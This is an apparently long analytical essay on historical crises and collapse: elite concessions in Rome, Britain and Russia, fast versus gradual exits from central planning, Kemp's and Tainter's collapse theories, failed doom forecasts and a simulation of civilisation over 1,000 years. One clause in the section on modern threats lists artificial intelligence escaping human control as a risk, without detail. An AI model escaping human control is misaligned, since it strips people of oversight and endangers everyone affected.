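The timing of events fits poorly with the claim that sharing wealth reduced unrest. Deadly violence in Britain had almost stopped before Parliament repealed the Corn Laws or gave working men the vote. American unrest fell sharply after the First World War, yet during the 1920s the rich took a growing share of income and the unions shrank. Large-scale redistribution came later, with the Depression, the New Deal and the Second World War.

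Goldstone's figures for English wages also don't fit well with Hoyer and colleagues' claim that wages rose during the Chartist period largely because of the reforms. They show real wages settling after 1830 at a higher level than in the 1820s and then staying flat, so most of the gain came before the reforms could have caused it. Political inclusion more plausibly made the difference in England than welfare did, since the Reform Act came just before the violence subsided.

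### What the four cases have in common

In Rome, the plebeians, or ordinary citizens, went on strike in 494 BC by withdrawing to a hill outside the city. They resented debt, military service and a closed aristocracy. Over the next two centuries they won land, an end to debt bondage and their own officials, the tribunes. From 287 BC their assembly could pass binding laws.

Alexander II abolished serfdom in 1861, after Russia lost the Crimean War. He also reformed the courts, widened access to education and reduced military service. But landowners resisted, and he had to make the freed peasants pay for their land over decades. Their total obligations hardly changed, and many ended up with less land than before.

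Hoyer and colleagues argue that in each case a substantial group of powerful people accepted losses early enough to matter. The state had or built the means to carry out the reforms, which addressed several grievances at once. By contrast, before the Taiping rebellion, China's Qing dynasty let more people pass the civil service examination without creating more posts. In the earlier example, this would mean more contenders for the same 100 offices.

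In a 2026 policy brief, Hoyer and colleagues use fourteenth-century Egypt as a contrast. The Mamluks, a military caste of former slave soldiers, ruled Egypt when floods and the Black Death struck. According to the brief, they spent heavily on monuments instead of relief, civil war and the murder of a sultan followed, and their empire collapsed "not long after".

The plague reached Egypt in 1347, 170 years before the Ottomans conquered Cairo in 1517. A different line of Mamluk sultans took over in 1382, and their state outlasted many of those in the historical samples. Borsch (2014), in *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt*, attributes the economic decline to a shortage of people. Egypt's farms depended on canals and dykes that needed constant labour, and repeated plagues ruined these canals and dykes over a century and a half.

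Rulers may still have made things worse. In *The Black Death in Egypt and England*, Borsch compares the two countries' farming economies, which were roughly equal in size before the plague, and argues that their landholding systems mainly determined which one recovered. Mamluk officers typically held the income from an estate only temporarily and lived in the city, so they had little reason to repair the estate's canals. This explanation is more convincing than extravagant building because it accounts for a decline that lasted for generations under many sultans.

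### Averted, postponed or moved elsewhere

Hoyer and colleagues chose these cases because they turned out well. Elites may have accepted similar losses in many other crises that did not end well. Resilience's *Reform or ruin* (2025) warns that four case studies could be cherry-picked.

The four societies may also have been under less pressure to begin with. Hoyer and colleagues find little sign of financial distress in Rome or England, so Goldstone's formula would predict a milder crisis there. (In a later brief they call British debt "skyrocketing", but most of it dated from the wars against France, which ended in 1815.) They insist that the responses of the powerful explain the mild outcomes more than lower pressure does, but they cannot separate the two explanations because they did not calculate psi for the four cases.

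England also had outlets that most countries lacked. Davis and Feeney stress emigration and the empire, which gave labourers land overseas and ambitious graduates colonial posts. In the 1850s about 58 of every 1,000 people left the British Isles, compared with about one in 1,000 in France. But these figures come from the decade after the danger had passed, and the one for the British Isles includes the Irish. Goldstone puts more weight on industrial jobs. In 1840 Britain had 33 steam horsepower per 1,000 people and France fewer than three, which makes industry the stronger explanation for the 1830s and 1840s.

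These outlets harmed other people. British settlers took land from the peoples of Australia, New Zealand and North America, with catastrophic results for those peoples. Rome settled its poor on land taken from its neighbours. The judgement that England averted a crisis also depends on leaving out Ireland, which had been part of the same state since 1801. The famine of the 1840s cut Ireland's population by about a quarter through death and emigration, so the same judgement would be hard to defend for the United Kingdom as a whole in that decade.

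The calm in Russia was brief. Revolutionaries assassinated Alexander II in 1881, and revolutions followed in 1905 and 1917. Hoyer and colleagues concede that the crisis was arguably "merely delayed". Rome's settlement lasted much longer, but a century of civil violence began after senators killed the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC. The Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, acknowledges that societies that averted crises rarely found permanent solutions.

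Hoyer and colleagues judge success over one or two generations, which is a lenient test if serious crises normally come every two centuries or so. With a constant risk of 0.5 per cent a year, a country has a 78 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without a crisis even without reforms. A country already in turmoil presumably faces a higher risk, so decades without a crisis are some evidence that its reforms worked, though not much.

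Postponement can still be worthwhile. In the 1860s, Alexander freed more than 20 million serfs without a civil war, while the United States freed about four million slaves through one. The revolution of 1917 came in the middle of a world war that had killed well over a million Russian soldiers, so nobody can say whether the settlement of 1861 would have failed in peacetime.

### Three exits from central planning

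Reformers in the communist countries had a harder task because they had to replace a whole economic system. Under central planning, officials set prices and told factories what to make and where to send it. China, Poland and Russia all abandoned this system within about two decades of one another, which makes them the best modern comparison of slow and fast reform.

China's leaders began reforming the economy in December 1978. Villages divided collective land among households, which had to deliver a quota to the state but could keep or sell the rest. By the end of 1983, nearly all villages had done so. The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated in 1992 that this change produced about half of the 42 per cent rise in crop output between 1978 and 1984.

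Factories came next, under a system of two prices. A mill might have to deliver 80 tonnes of steel at the planned price of 100 yuan a tonne, but be free to sell anything beyond that on the market for 150. Customers who relied on planned steel still get it cheaply, so they do not lose. The mill decides whether to make an 81st tonne based on the market price. *Reform without Losers* (Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland, 2000) showed that this system can bring the efficiency of a market while protecting everyone's existing income, provided the state enforces the planned deliveries.

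Officials could also profit from the gap between the prices by buying at 100 and reselling at 150. Anger at this corruption, together with high inflation, helped bring crowds onto the streets in 1989, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more, in Beijing.

Poland's first government after the revolutions of 1989 inherited severe shortages and runaway inflation. On 1 January 1990 it freed most prices, cut subsidies and opened the country to trade. Prices rose by almost 80 per cent that January, but by less than 5 per cent in March. Unemployment, which had officially not existed, reached 16 per cent by the end of 1993. The government sold its large factories much more slowly, so this famous case of shock therapy was partly gradual.

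Russia freed most prices on 2 January 1992, a week after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, which wiped out people's savings. Between 1992 and 1994 the government transferred thousands of large firms to private owners, mostly by giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares.

| | China | Poland | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers in farming at the start | About 70% | About 25% | About 14% |
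| Output | Grew about sixfold, 1978–1998 | Fell 18%, 1989–1991 | Fell about 43%, 1990–1998 |
| Return to the earlier level | No overall fall | By 1996 | About 2007 |
| Male life expectancy | 66.3 in 1981, 66.8 in 1990 | 66.7 in 1989, 66.1 in 1991, 67.6 in 1995 | 63.8 in 1990, 57.6 in 1994 |

These mostly official figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The economic historian Angus Maddison put China's growth between 1978 and 1995 at 7.5 per cent a year, well below the official rate of nearly 10. The figures also overstate Russia's decline, because Soviet output included goods that nobody would have chosen to buy and Russian statisticians missed much of the new private trade. Russia's electricity production fell by only about a quarter between 1990 and 1998.

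A 2003 study in the BMJ by Tamara Men and colleagues estimated that 2.5 to 3 million Russians died prematurely in middle age between 1992 and 2001. Economic reform was not the only cause. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had cut deaths in the late 1980s, so some rise was likely once vodka became cheap again. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee linked mass privatisation to a rise of about 13 per cent in the death rate of working-age men across the former communist countries. Other researchers found that the link disappeared when they made modest changes to the method. There is strong evidence that economic disruption and drinking both caused deaths, but the share due to privatisation itself remains uncertain.

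### The arguments for speed and for sequence

Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who advised the Polish and Russian governments, argued for moving quickly. Shops were empty and money was losing its value, so waiting was harmful too. Partial reform also encourages theft. If the state frees some firms' prices but holds down others', suppliers divert materials to firms that are allowed to pay more, and factories that need those materials stop. And a new government has only a short time to act before the people who lose from reform organise against it.

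Sachs blames much of the failure in Russia on missing foreign help, so Russia's record does not disprove his case for rapid reform. Western governments gave Poland a fund to support its currency and cancelled half of the debt it owed them, but Russia got no comparable relief in 1992.

Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, attacked the fast approach in his 1999 lecture *Whither Reform?* He argued that private ownership does little good without competition, working courts and honest financial markets, all of which take time to build. Suppose a factory is worth 100 to an owner who keeps it running for years, or 40 to one who strips it and sends the money abroad. An owner who sees less than a 40 per cent chance of keeping the factory does better to strip it, so fast privatisation under these conditions rewards looting.

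Roland and Mathias Dewatripont added an argument about uncertainty. In a simple example, a two-part reform has an even chance of success. The country gains 100 if it works, but undoing both parts costs 60 if it fails. Doing everything at once is therefore worth 20 on average, half of 100 minus half of 60.

Now suppose that the government tries one part first and learns whether the whole reform will work. The half-reformed period costs 10, and undoing one part costs only 20. The average value rises to 30, which is half of 100, minus half of 20, minus 10. Going slowly is better only if the half-reformed period costs less than 20.

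Much of the dispute is about the size of that interim cost. It was low in Chinese farming, where a village could divide its land without waiting for the rest of the economy. It was probably high in Poland in 1989, when prices were out of control. The Soviet Union also tried partial reform from 1988, when Gorbachev gave state firms more freedom over output and wages but left most prices fixed, and shortages grew worse. Russia's failed attempt at rapid reform therefore came after a failed attempt at gradual reform.

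### Why the three countries are hard to compare

China began its reforms with a poorer and simpler economy than the Soviet Union's. Fewer than one in five Chinese workers had a state job, so new businesses could hire farmers without first closing anything down. In the Soviet Union almost everyone already worked for the state, so one part of the economy could grow only if another shrank. Sachs and Wing Thye Woo made this case in 1994 and pointed to Vietnam, another country of farmers, which freed most prices abruptly in 1989 and kept growing.

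Complexity made the Soviet economy fragile, which is consistent with Tainter's argument. Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer argued in *Disorganization* (1997) that planned industry depended on long chains of suppliers with no alternatives. If a product needs 20 parts and each supplier has a 3 per cent chance of failing to deliver, all 20 arrive only 54 per cent of the time. A farmer who needs only seed and fertiliser gets both 94 per cent of the time. They found that output fell further in industries with more complex products. By 1998 about half of Russian industrial sales were by barter.

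The Soviet Union had also just broken up into fifteen countries, which divided its factories and railways among them. For a time, their central banks could all issue credit in the same currency. Poland kept its borders and its civil service. China's Communist Party never lost control, so it could enforce deliveries under the old plan while a market grew alongside it. Russia's reformers were reacting to a collapse of revenue and authority that had already happened, as were the Byzantine emperors who simplified their government after losing their richest provinces.

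Output also fell in other Soviet successor states, even where reform was slower than in Russia. Ukraine freed its economy later and more hesitantly, and its output fell by about 60 per cent. Belarus and Uzbekistan also reformed slowly but had smaller falls than Russia. In Georgia, where separatist and civil wars broke out, output fell by roughly 70 per cent. Vladimir Popov compared the former communist countries in 2000 and found that the speed of liberalisation explained little of the difference in their output once he allowed for their starting conditions and the strength of their institutions.

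Neither gradual nor rapid reform was generally more successful. There is stronger evidence that reform went badly, whatever its pace, where the state could no longer collect taxes or enforce contracts.

### Fast rules, slow harm

Economists call any move away from central planning a transition. If the term is limited to changes without large losses, it fits China's reforms, nearly fits Poland's and does not fit Russia's.

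Poland's output fell by an average of about 9 per cent a year during its slump, and Russia's by a little under 7 per cent. But Poland's slump lasted two years and Russia's about eight, so Poland's output fell much less in total.

China's slow reform also harmed people. When villages broke up their collective farms, they lost the funds that had paid for basic medical care. The share of villages with cooperative health schemes fell from about 90 per cent in the late 1970s to about 5 per cent by the mid-1980s. State firms put off most of their job cuts until the late 1990s, then laid off more than 25 million workers in a few years. Gradual change was harsher in Egypt after the plague, where farmers lived with failing canals for generations while their rulers stayed in power.

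East Germany had the most abrupt change. It adopted West Germany's currency in July 1990 and West Germany's laws that October, and its industrial output fell by more than half within about two years. Yet after a brief dip, life expectancy there rose through the 1990s, while West German taxpayers paid for East Germans' pensions and unemployment benefits.

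## What the past licenses us to predict about catastrophe

West Germany cushioned East Germany's breakdown, but no outside economy could do the same for the whole world. Some writers therefore expect a failure of the world economy to be worse than anything in history, while others see little cause for alarm in the same past.

Cribb (2025), in *'Died of a delusion'*, makes the boldest pessimistic case. Cribb calls the collapse of modern civilisation inevitable because it has already happened to past civilisations at least 90 times, and expects wealth and food to vanish "in the blink of an eye". A more careful version has four premises:

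- The present world economy is unsustainable.
- Unsustainable systems end abruptly.
- Institutions will not adapt in time.
- An abrupt end now would be a catastrophe.

The optimistic argument is shorter. Most past endings were slow, partial and survivable, and the present resembles the past, so a catastrophe is unlikely.

The pessimistic argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a 66 per cent chance. At 70 per cent each, the combined chance is 24 per cent. That would still be alarming, and a catastrophe could also have another cause, since a nuclear war could destroy even a sustainable economy.

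### Does an unsustainable economy have to crash?

The world gets about four-fifths of its energy from coal, oil and gas, and burns them far faster than they form. In that sense its economy is unsustainable, but a practice can end while the economy around it carries on. When American whalers ran short of whales, households lit their lamps with kerosene. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 85 per cent between 2010 and 2020, so solar power may replace coal in the same way, though fertile soil and a stable climate are much harder to replace.

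The claim that unsustainable systems end abruptly is the weakest of the four. In the models, the outcome depends on factors such as storage, delays and how fast a resource regrows, and only about one in twenty crises in the Crisis Database ended in collapse. Roman adds that shortages, invasions and class conflict occur throughout a society's life, and that people usually organise to deal with shortages. The last of these problems before a collapse therefore cannot by itself explain why the society fell then and not earlier.

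Institutions have adapted in time on a global scale at least once. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and countries have since phased out almost 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. But only a few companies made these chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. By contrast, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1990.

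Tainter doubts that any country will choose to slow its own economy, because doing so would risk domination by another. This is a serious obstacle, though the ozone treaty dealt with a version of it by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. No treaty restricts trade in fossil fuels in this way.

### Kemp on who gains from collapse

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) argues that past collapses often helped ordinary people but that a global one would not. Kemp counts a societal collapse only when government, the economy and population all break down together, quickly and lastingly, which is not how most states ended.

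Kemp replaces the word "civilisation" with "Goliath", by which he means a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. In *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, Wismayer writes that Goliaths grow where rulers can seize storable goods such as grain, monopolise the best weapons and stop people from leaving. Elites then compete for status and take more and more from everyone else, until a rebellion, drought or invasion brings the weakened society down.

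Kemp's modern example of a beneficial collapse is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. A decade later, 30 per cent fewer mothers were dying in childbirth, infant mortality was down 24 per cent and extreme poverty had fallen by almost 20 per cent. Most of these measures also improved relative to Kenya, Ethiopia and Djibouti, although school enrolment and adult literacy got worse.

Comparing Somalia at two dates leaves out the years between them. War and famine killed more than 200,000 Somalis in the early 1990s, and the later mortality rates do not include those deaths. Somalis also received food aid and money from relatives abroad, and a global collapse would cut off both.

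Kemp finds little sign of mass starvation in Egypt after the Old Kingdom fell, although the provincial governor Ankhtifi claimed in a tomb inscription that people in Upper Egypt had eaten their own children. Kemp notes that the tombs of ordinary people became richer and more common, and also cites the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a poem that complains about poor people acquiring beds and tombs.

The tombs are good evidence that some commoners gained. The poem is much weaker evidence, because many Egyptologists think the poet lived centuries later. Kemp also treats the poem's complaints about the newly rich as confirmation while discounting accounts of famine in such texts.

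The fall of the western Roman Empire cannot have started the recovery in people's body size, which was already under way. Wismayer reports Kemp's figure that people at the end of the western empire were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued. But Willem Jongman and colleagues, who studied about 10,000 skeletons, found in 2019 that body size had begun to recover in the second century AD, some three hundred years before the last western emperor lost his throne. They also found that Romans were smaller in periods when they ate better, and suggested that crowding and trade had spread disease.

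*EHUM Talk* (NDIAS, 2023), an abstract for a lecture by Kemp, describes collapses as "usually" good for most people. The book says more cautiously that many collapses may have been a net benefit for many citizens. I find the more cautious claim believable, especially for people who escaped heavy taxes or forced labour, but it doesn't establish how many others died.

Kemp's explanation of collapse also has a weakness. Wismayer reports that signs of rising inequality came before decline in almost every case, and that Kemp sees the same signs today. But Kemp also calls growing wealth inequality close to "an iron law" of history. If inequality is that common, it would come before most collapses even if it caused none of them. To use it as a warning, a researcher would have to show that inequality grew faster before collapses than at other times.

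Reviewers have objected to other parts of the book. One review quoted by Book Marks says that the thesis "begins to fray badly" and that Kemp admits to much educated guesswork about prehistory. In *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026), published by Resilience, the Australian academic Ted Trainer accepts the diagnosis but calls the final pages "stunningly naive and useless". Kemp's remedies include higher taxes on wealth, a global minimum wage and cancelling debts, and Trainer sees no way to make a ruling elite accept them.

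Trainer hopes instead for a "Goldilocks collapse", large enough to end capitalism but not total, after which people would build self-sufficient local communities. This is riskier than anything Kemp proposes, because there is no historical evidence that people can choose the size of a collapse.

### What is different now

The average European uses about 230,000 calories a day, counting fuel and electricity as well as food, compared with about 4,000 for a hunter-gatherer in the last ice age. Kemp concludes that people today have more to lose from a collapse. More than half of all people live in cities, where they depend on others for food and water. Kemp made a similar case in the earlier Aeon essay, noting that few people in industrial societies know how a zip works.

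The essay illustrates dependence on electricity by contrasting the New York blackout of July 1977, when police arrested 4,500 looters, with 1877, when most residents would hardly have noticed a loss of electricity. But a much larger blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and New York stayed largely calm. Losing power for a day or two therefore does not always lead to disorder, even in a city that depends on it. A blackout of several months would be more serious, since water pumps, refrigerators and petrol stations all need power.

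Trade makes small disasters easier to survive but can spread large ones. Suppose ten regions each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a failed harvest every year. If they don't trade, each region goes hungry about once a decade. If they share their food, and seven good harvests are enough for all ten regions, nobody goes hungry unless at least four harvests fail. That happens only about once in 78 years, but then all ten regions go hungry at once.

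This also makes a good record less reassuring than it looks. The ten trading regions would have a 36 per cent chance of going 80 years without a shared famine, and after that long their people could easily conclude that the danger had gone. The example also assumes that harvests fail independently, but a change in the world's climate could make several fail at once.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested a connected world. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2 per cent of the world's population. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2021. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators approved the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. The Romans had no comparable science when an epidemic struck in 165. A virus as infectious but many times deadlier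 would have been a much harder test, because essential workers might have stayed at home.

Wealth also provides some slack. The world harvests about three billion tonnes of cereals a year, roughly a kilogram or 3,400 calories per person per day. Animals eat about a third of it. If a third of the harvest were lost, the rest could still supply about 2,300 calories per person per day, as long as people ate the grain now fed to animals and governments moved grain to where it was needed. Stocks provide less slack, since they would cover less than four months of consumption.

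Large states can move food and money from one region to another, but they can also spread a mistake. China's government persisted with disastrous farm policies between 1959 and 1961, and tens of millions of people starved. Larger states did not last longer in the past. Kemp gives an average lifespan of 326 years for all states and 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometres. About thirty countries are that large today, including Chad, Mali and the United States, so area alone is a poor guide to a modern state's strength.

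Tainter expects the next collapse to be global, because complex societies now fill the world and neighbours would support or take over any single state that began to fail. Somalia is a partial exception. It had no effective national government for many years, yet no neighbour absorbed it and its failure did not spread worldwide, which suggests that one country's collapse can still stay local.

Kemp's list of modern threats includes nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Nuclear war is the clearest break with the past. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. The estimate assumes that countries stop trading food, and researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but even a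 fifth of those deaths would exceed the toll of any event in history.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 4 per cent throughout, the world would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. If it had been 1 per cent, the chance would have been 44 per cent. This record is therefore good evidence against the higher risk but not against the lower one, which would still make a nuclear war more likely than not within a century.

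By the essay's count, the Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up, and nobody fired one. This shows that a nuclear state can fall apart without a nuclear war. But the leaders in Moscow kept control of the weapons, and other governments paid to secure them. One case under those conditions is weak evidence about what would happen if several nuclear states failed together.

### Forecasts that failed, and one that came close

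Levy (2024), in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, observes that predictions of doom have never come true. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, point out that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure", because a correct one would leave nobody to record it. If 100 planets each had a 1 per cent chance of destruction every year, about 45 would remain after 80 years, and historians on all 45 could truthfully write that every prediction of doom had been wrong.

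This defence works only for forecasts of extinction. People do survive famines, revolutions and world wars, so they can check forecasts of those, and some have been right. In 1887 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, predicted a European war in which eight to ten million soldiers would kill one another, famine would spread and monarchies would fall, all within three or four years. The First World War killed about that many soldiers in just over four years and brought down the Russian, German, Austrian and Ottoman monarchies.

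The biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known failed forecast. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade. The world death rate, which Ehrlich said was bound to rise substantially, fell by about a quarter between 1970 and 1990.

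Ehrlich underestimated how quickly farmers would change what they grew. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as farmers adopted new high-yielding varieties and used more fertiliser. Ehrlich had written that no emergency programme could prevent the famines, so their prevention counts against his forecast. Hunger was still a real danger, and a warning can be useful even if people prevent what it describes. In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the book's most serious flaw was perhaps that it had been much too optimistic, and it is hard to see what evidence could have persuaded them that it was too pessimistic.

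A bet in 1980 tested Ehrlich's views more fairly. The economist Julian Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and wagered that their prices, adjusted for inflation, would fall over ten years. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The result fits the view that people find substitutes and new supplies, but luck played a part. In 2010, economists found that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900.

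Peter Turchin made a better forecast in 2010, when he warned in a letter to Nature that political instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. He cited stagnant wages, too many graduates competing for elite jobs and rising public debt. He also noted that American violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested another peak around 2020. In the summer of 2020, millions of Americans joined protests after a police officer killed George Floyd, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reviewed the forecast in 2020 by counting demonstrations and riots, and found that both had increased in the United States and several European countries.

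Turchin's forecast specified a place, a direction and a decade, so a quiet decade would have refuted it. But it set no threshold for how much unrest would count as success. Someone with no theory might have given unrest an even chance of increasing. If Turchin's theory made an increase 90 per cent likely, a reader who began with equal confidence in both views should now give the theory a 64 per cent chance of being right, a modest gain. The forecast was about unrest, so its success is only weak evidence about whether the United States will collapse.

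Many forecasts of catastrophic climate change have also missed their dates. Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 of them, going back to 1970, and the deadlines for 48 had passed without the predicted disaster by the end of 2020. They also found that forecasts that mention uncertainty get less attention online, and that scientists mention it far more often than other people do. The forecasts the public remembers are therefore probably more confident than those most scientists would make. The failed forecasts are not evidence against the measured warming.

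Kemp avoids this trap by giving no date. In the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'* (Carrington, 2025), he says that nobody can "put a date on Doomsday" but that self-inflicted collapse is the most likely outcome. Kemp's publisher, Penguin, says a future collapse is likely to be "global, swift and irreversible". Leaving out the date is honest, but it also means that no number of good years could show the forecast to be wrong, unless Kemp says how likely collapse is by a particular year.

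### A thousand years in a simulation

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten imagined futures for human civilisation over 1,000 years. Its aim is to estimate how much of the time a civilisation would be active enough for distant astronomers to detect.

Each future begins with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year. Civilisation collapses when the stock reaches zero, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a set number of years before restarting with a fraction of the original stock. In the table, dividing the first column of numbers by the second gives the years until the stock runs out. The results come from 200 runs of each scenario.

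| Scenario | Stock at the start | Used each year | Years until it runs out | Yearly chance of disaster | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | Never | 0 | No run collapses |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 0.05% | About two-thirds of runs never collapse |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 1.0 | 1,600 | 0.5% | Every run collapses, about 4.5 times on average |
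| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 692 | 0 | Every run collapses, about 1.5 times |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 240 | 0 | Every run collapses, about 6.6 times |

Seven of the ten scenarios collapse in every run, but this is mostly a result of arithmetic rather than a finding about civilisation. Simple division shows that six of them have too small a stock to last 1,000 years. The seventh, Sword of Damocles, has less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping disaster for that long. The only two scenarios that never collapse are the two in which people use up nothing and disasters cannot happen.

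Living with the Land shows how much the results depend on the chosen numbers. Blanco and colleagues describe it as a low-impact society but give it the highest depletion rate of the ten. After each collapse, it stays inactive for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, enough for only 24 years. It is active for about 38 per cent of the millennium, but would be active for 70 per cent if it restarted with 80 per cent of its original stock instead of 10 per cent.

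If its people used 0.59 units a year instead of 2.5, the stock would last 1,017 years. The scenario would then count as a complete success, because the simulation stops 17 years before the collapse. Some of the sharp thresholds that Blanco and colleagues report may come from this cut-off. The resource never regrows while people are using it, so any use eventually leads to collapse.

Technology improves every year in the simulation but does not affect consumption, the number of disasters or the speed of recovery, so the model cannot test whether science would help. It also cannot show whether a civilisation would end gradually, because every collapse happens in a single one-year step. The model contains no people, so it does not measure deaths.

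Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation", and they describe the linear growth of technology as a significant simplification. Their simulation is useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies. Their suggestion that seed banks and stores of practical knowledge could speed recovery is sensible, though it does not need a simulation to support it. But they go too far in concluding that a civilisation's fate appears to be "less a matter of luck than of design", because they chose the designs and set the role of chance in the model.

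### That it will end, when, how fast and how badly

The easiest forecast to get right is that a system will end, since every ancient state has ended. But this forecast gives little guidance, because an economy can end by changing into another kind of economy, as China's planned economy did.

The record gives much less support to forecasts of when a catastrophe will happen. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a method that needs only a thing's present age. If people observe it at a random moment in its life, there is a 95 per cent chance that the moment falls outside the first and last fortieth of that life. In that case, its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For an industrial economy about 250 years old, this gives a remaining life of between about six and 9,750 years. Roman considers such ranges too wide to be informative, and doubts that the present is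 a typical moment, given how fast population and technology have changed.

Better evidence only sometimes narrows the range. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He was only seven years out, and he correctly expected the non-Russian republics to break away. But he thought a long war with China would bring the country down, and he expected much more violence than there was. World3's standard run, by contrast, was wrong about its original dates. An occasional near miss does not show that anyone has a reliable method.

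The past supports a rough ordering of how quickly different parts of a society can fail. Governments can fall in weeks, and their revenue can disappear within a lifetime. Large populations usually take generations to shrink, unless disease, war or famine kills people or they can move elsewhere. A more exact forecast would need measurements of the particular system, such as how much food it stores and how long its people take to respond. Warning signals cannot yet substitute for these measurements, because they also appear before gradual changes and when no change follows.

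How much people suffer when a system ends depends heavily on whether they can leave and whether outsiders can help. The Hohokam had few places to go and suffered for generations, while East Germans had financial support from West German taxpayers. A collapse that struck every region at once would therefore probably be much deadlier than a local one of the same depth, because people would have nowhere to flee and nobody to send them food. We can't infer from these cases how likely such a collapse is, and historians can't estimate its death toll by scaling up Rome or the Maya. Any such estimate has to come from research on crops, disease and infrastructure.
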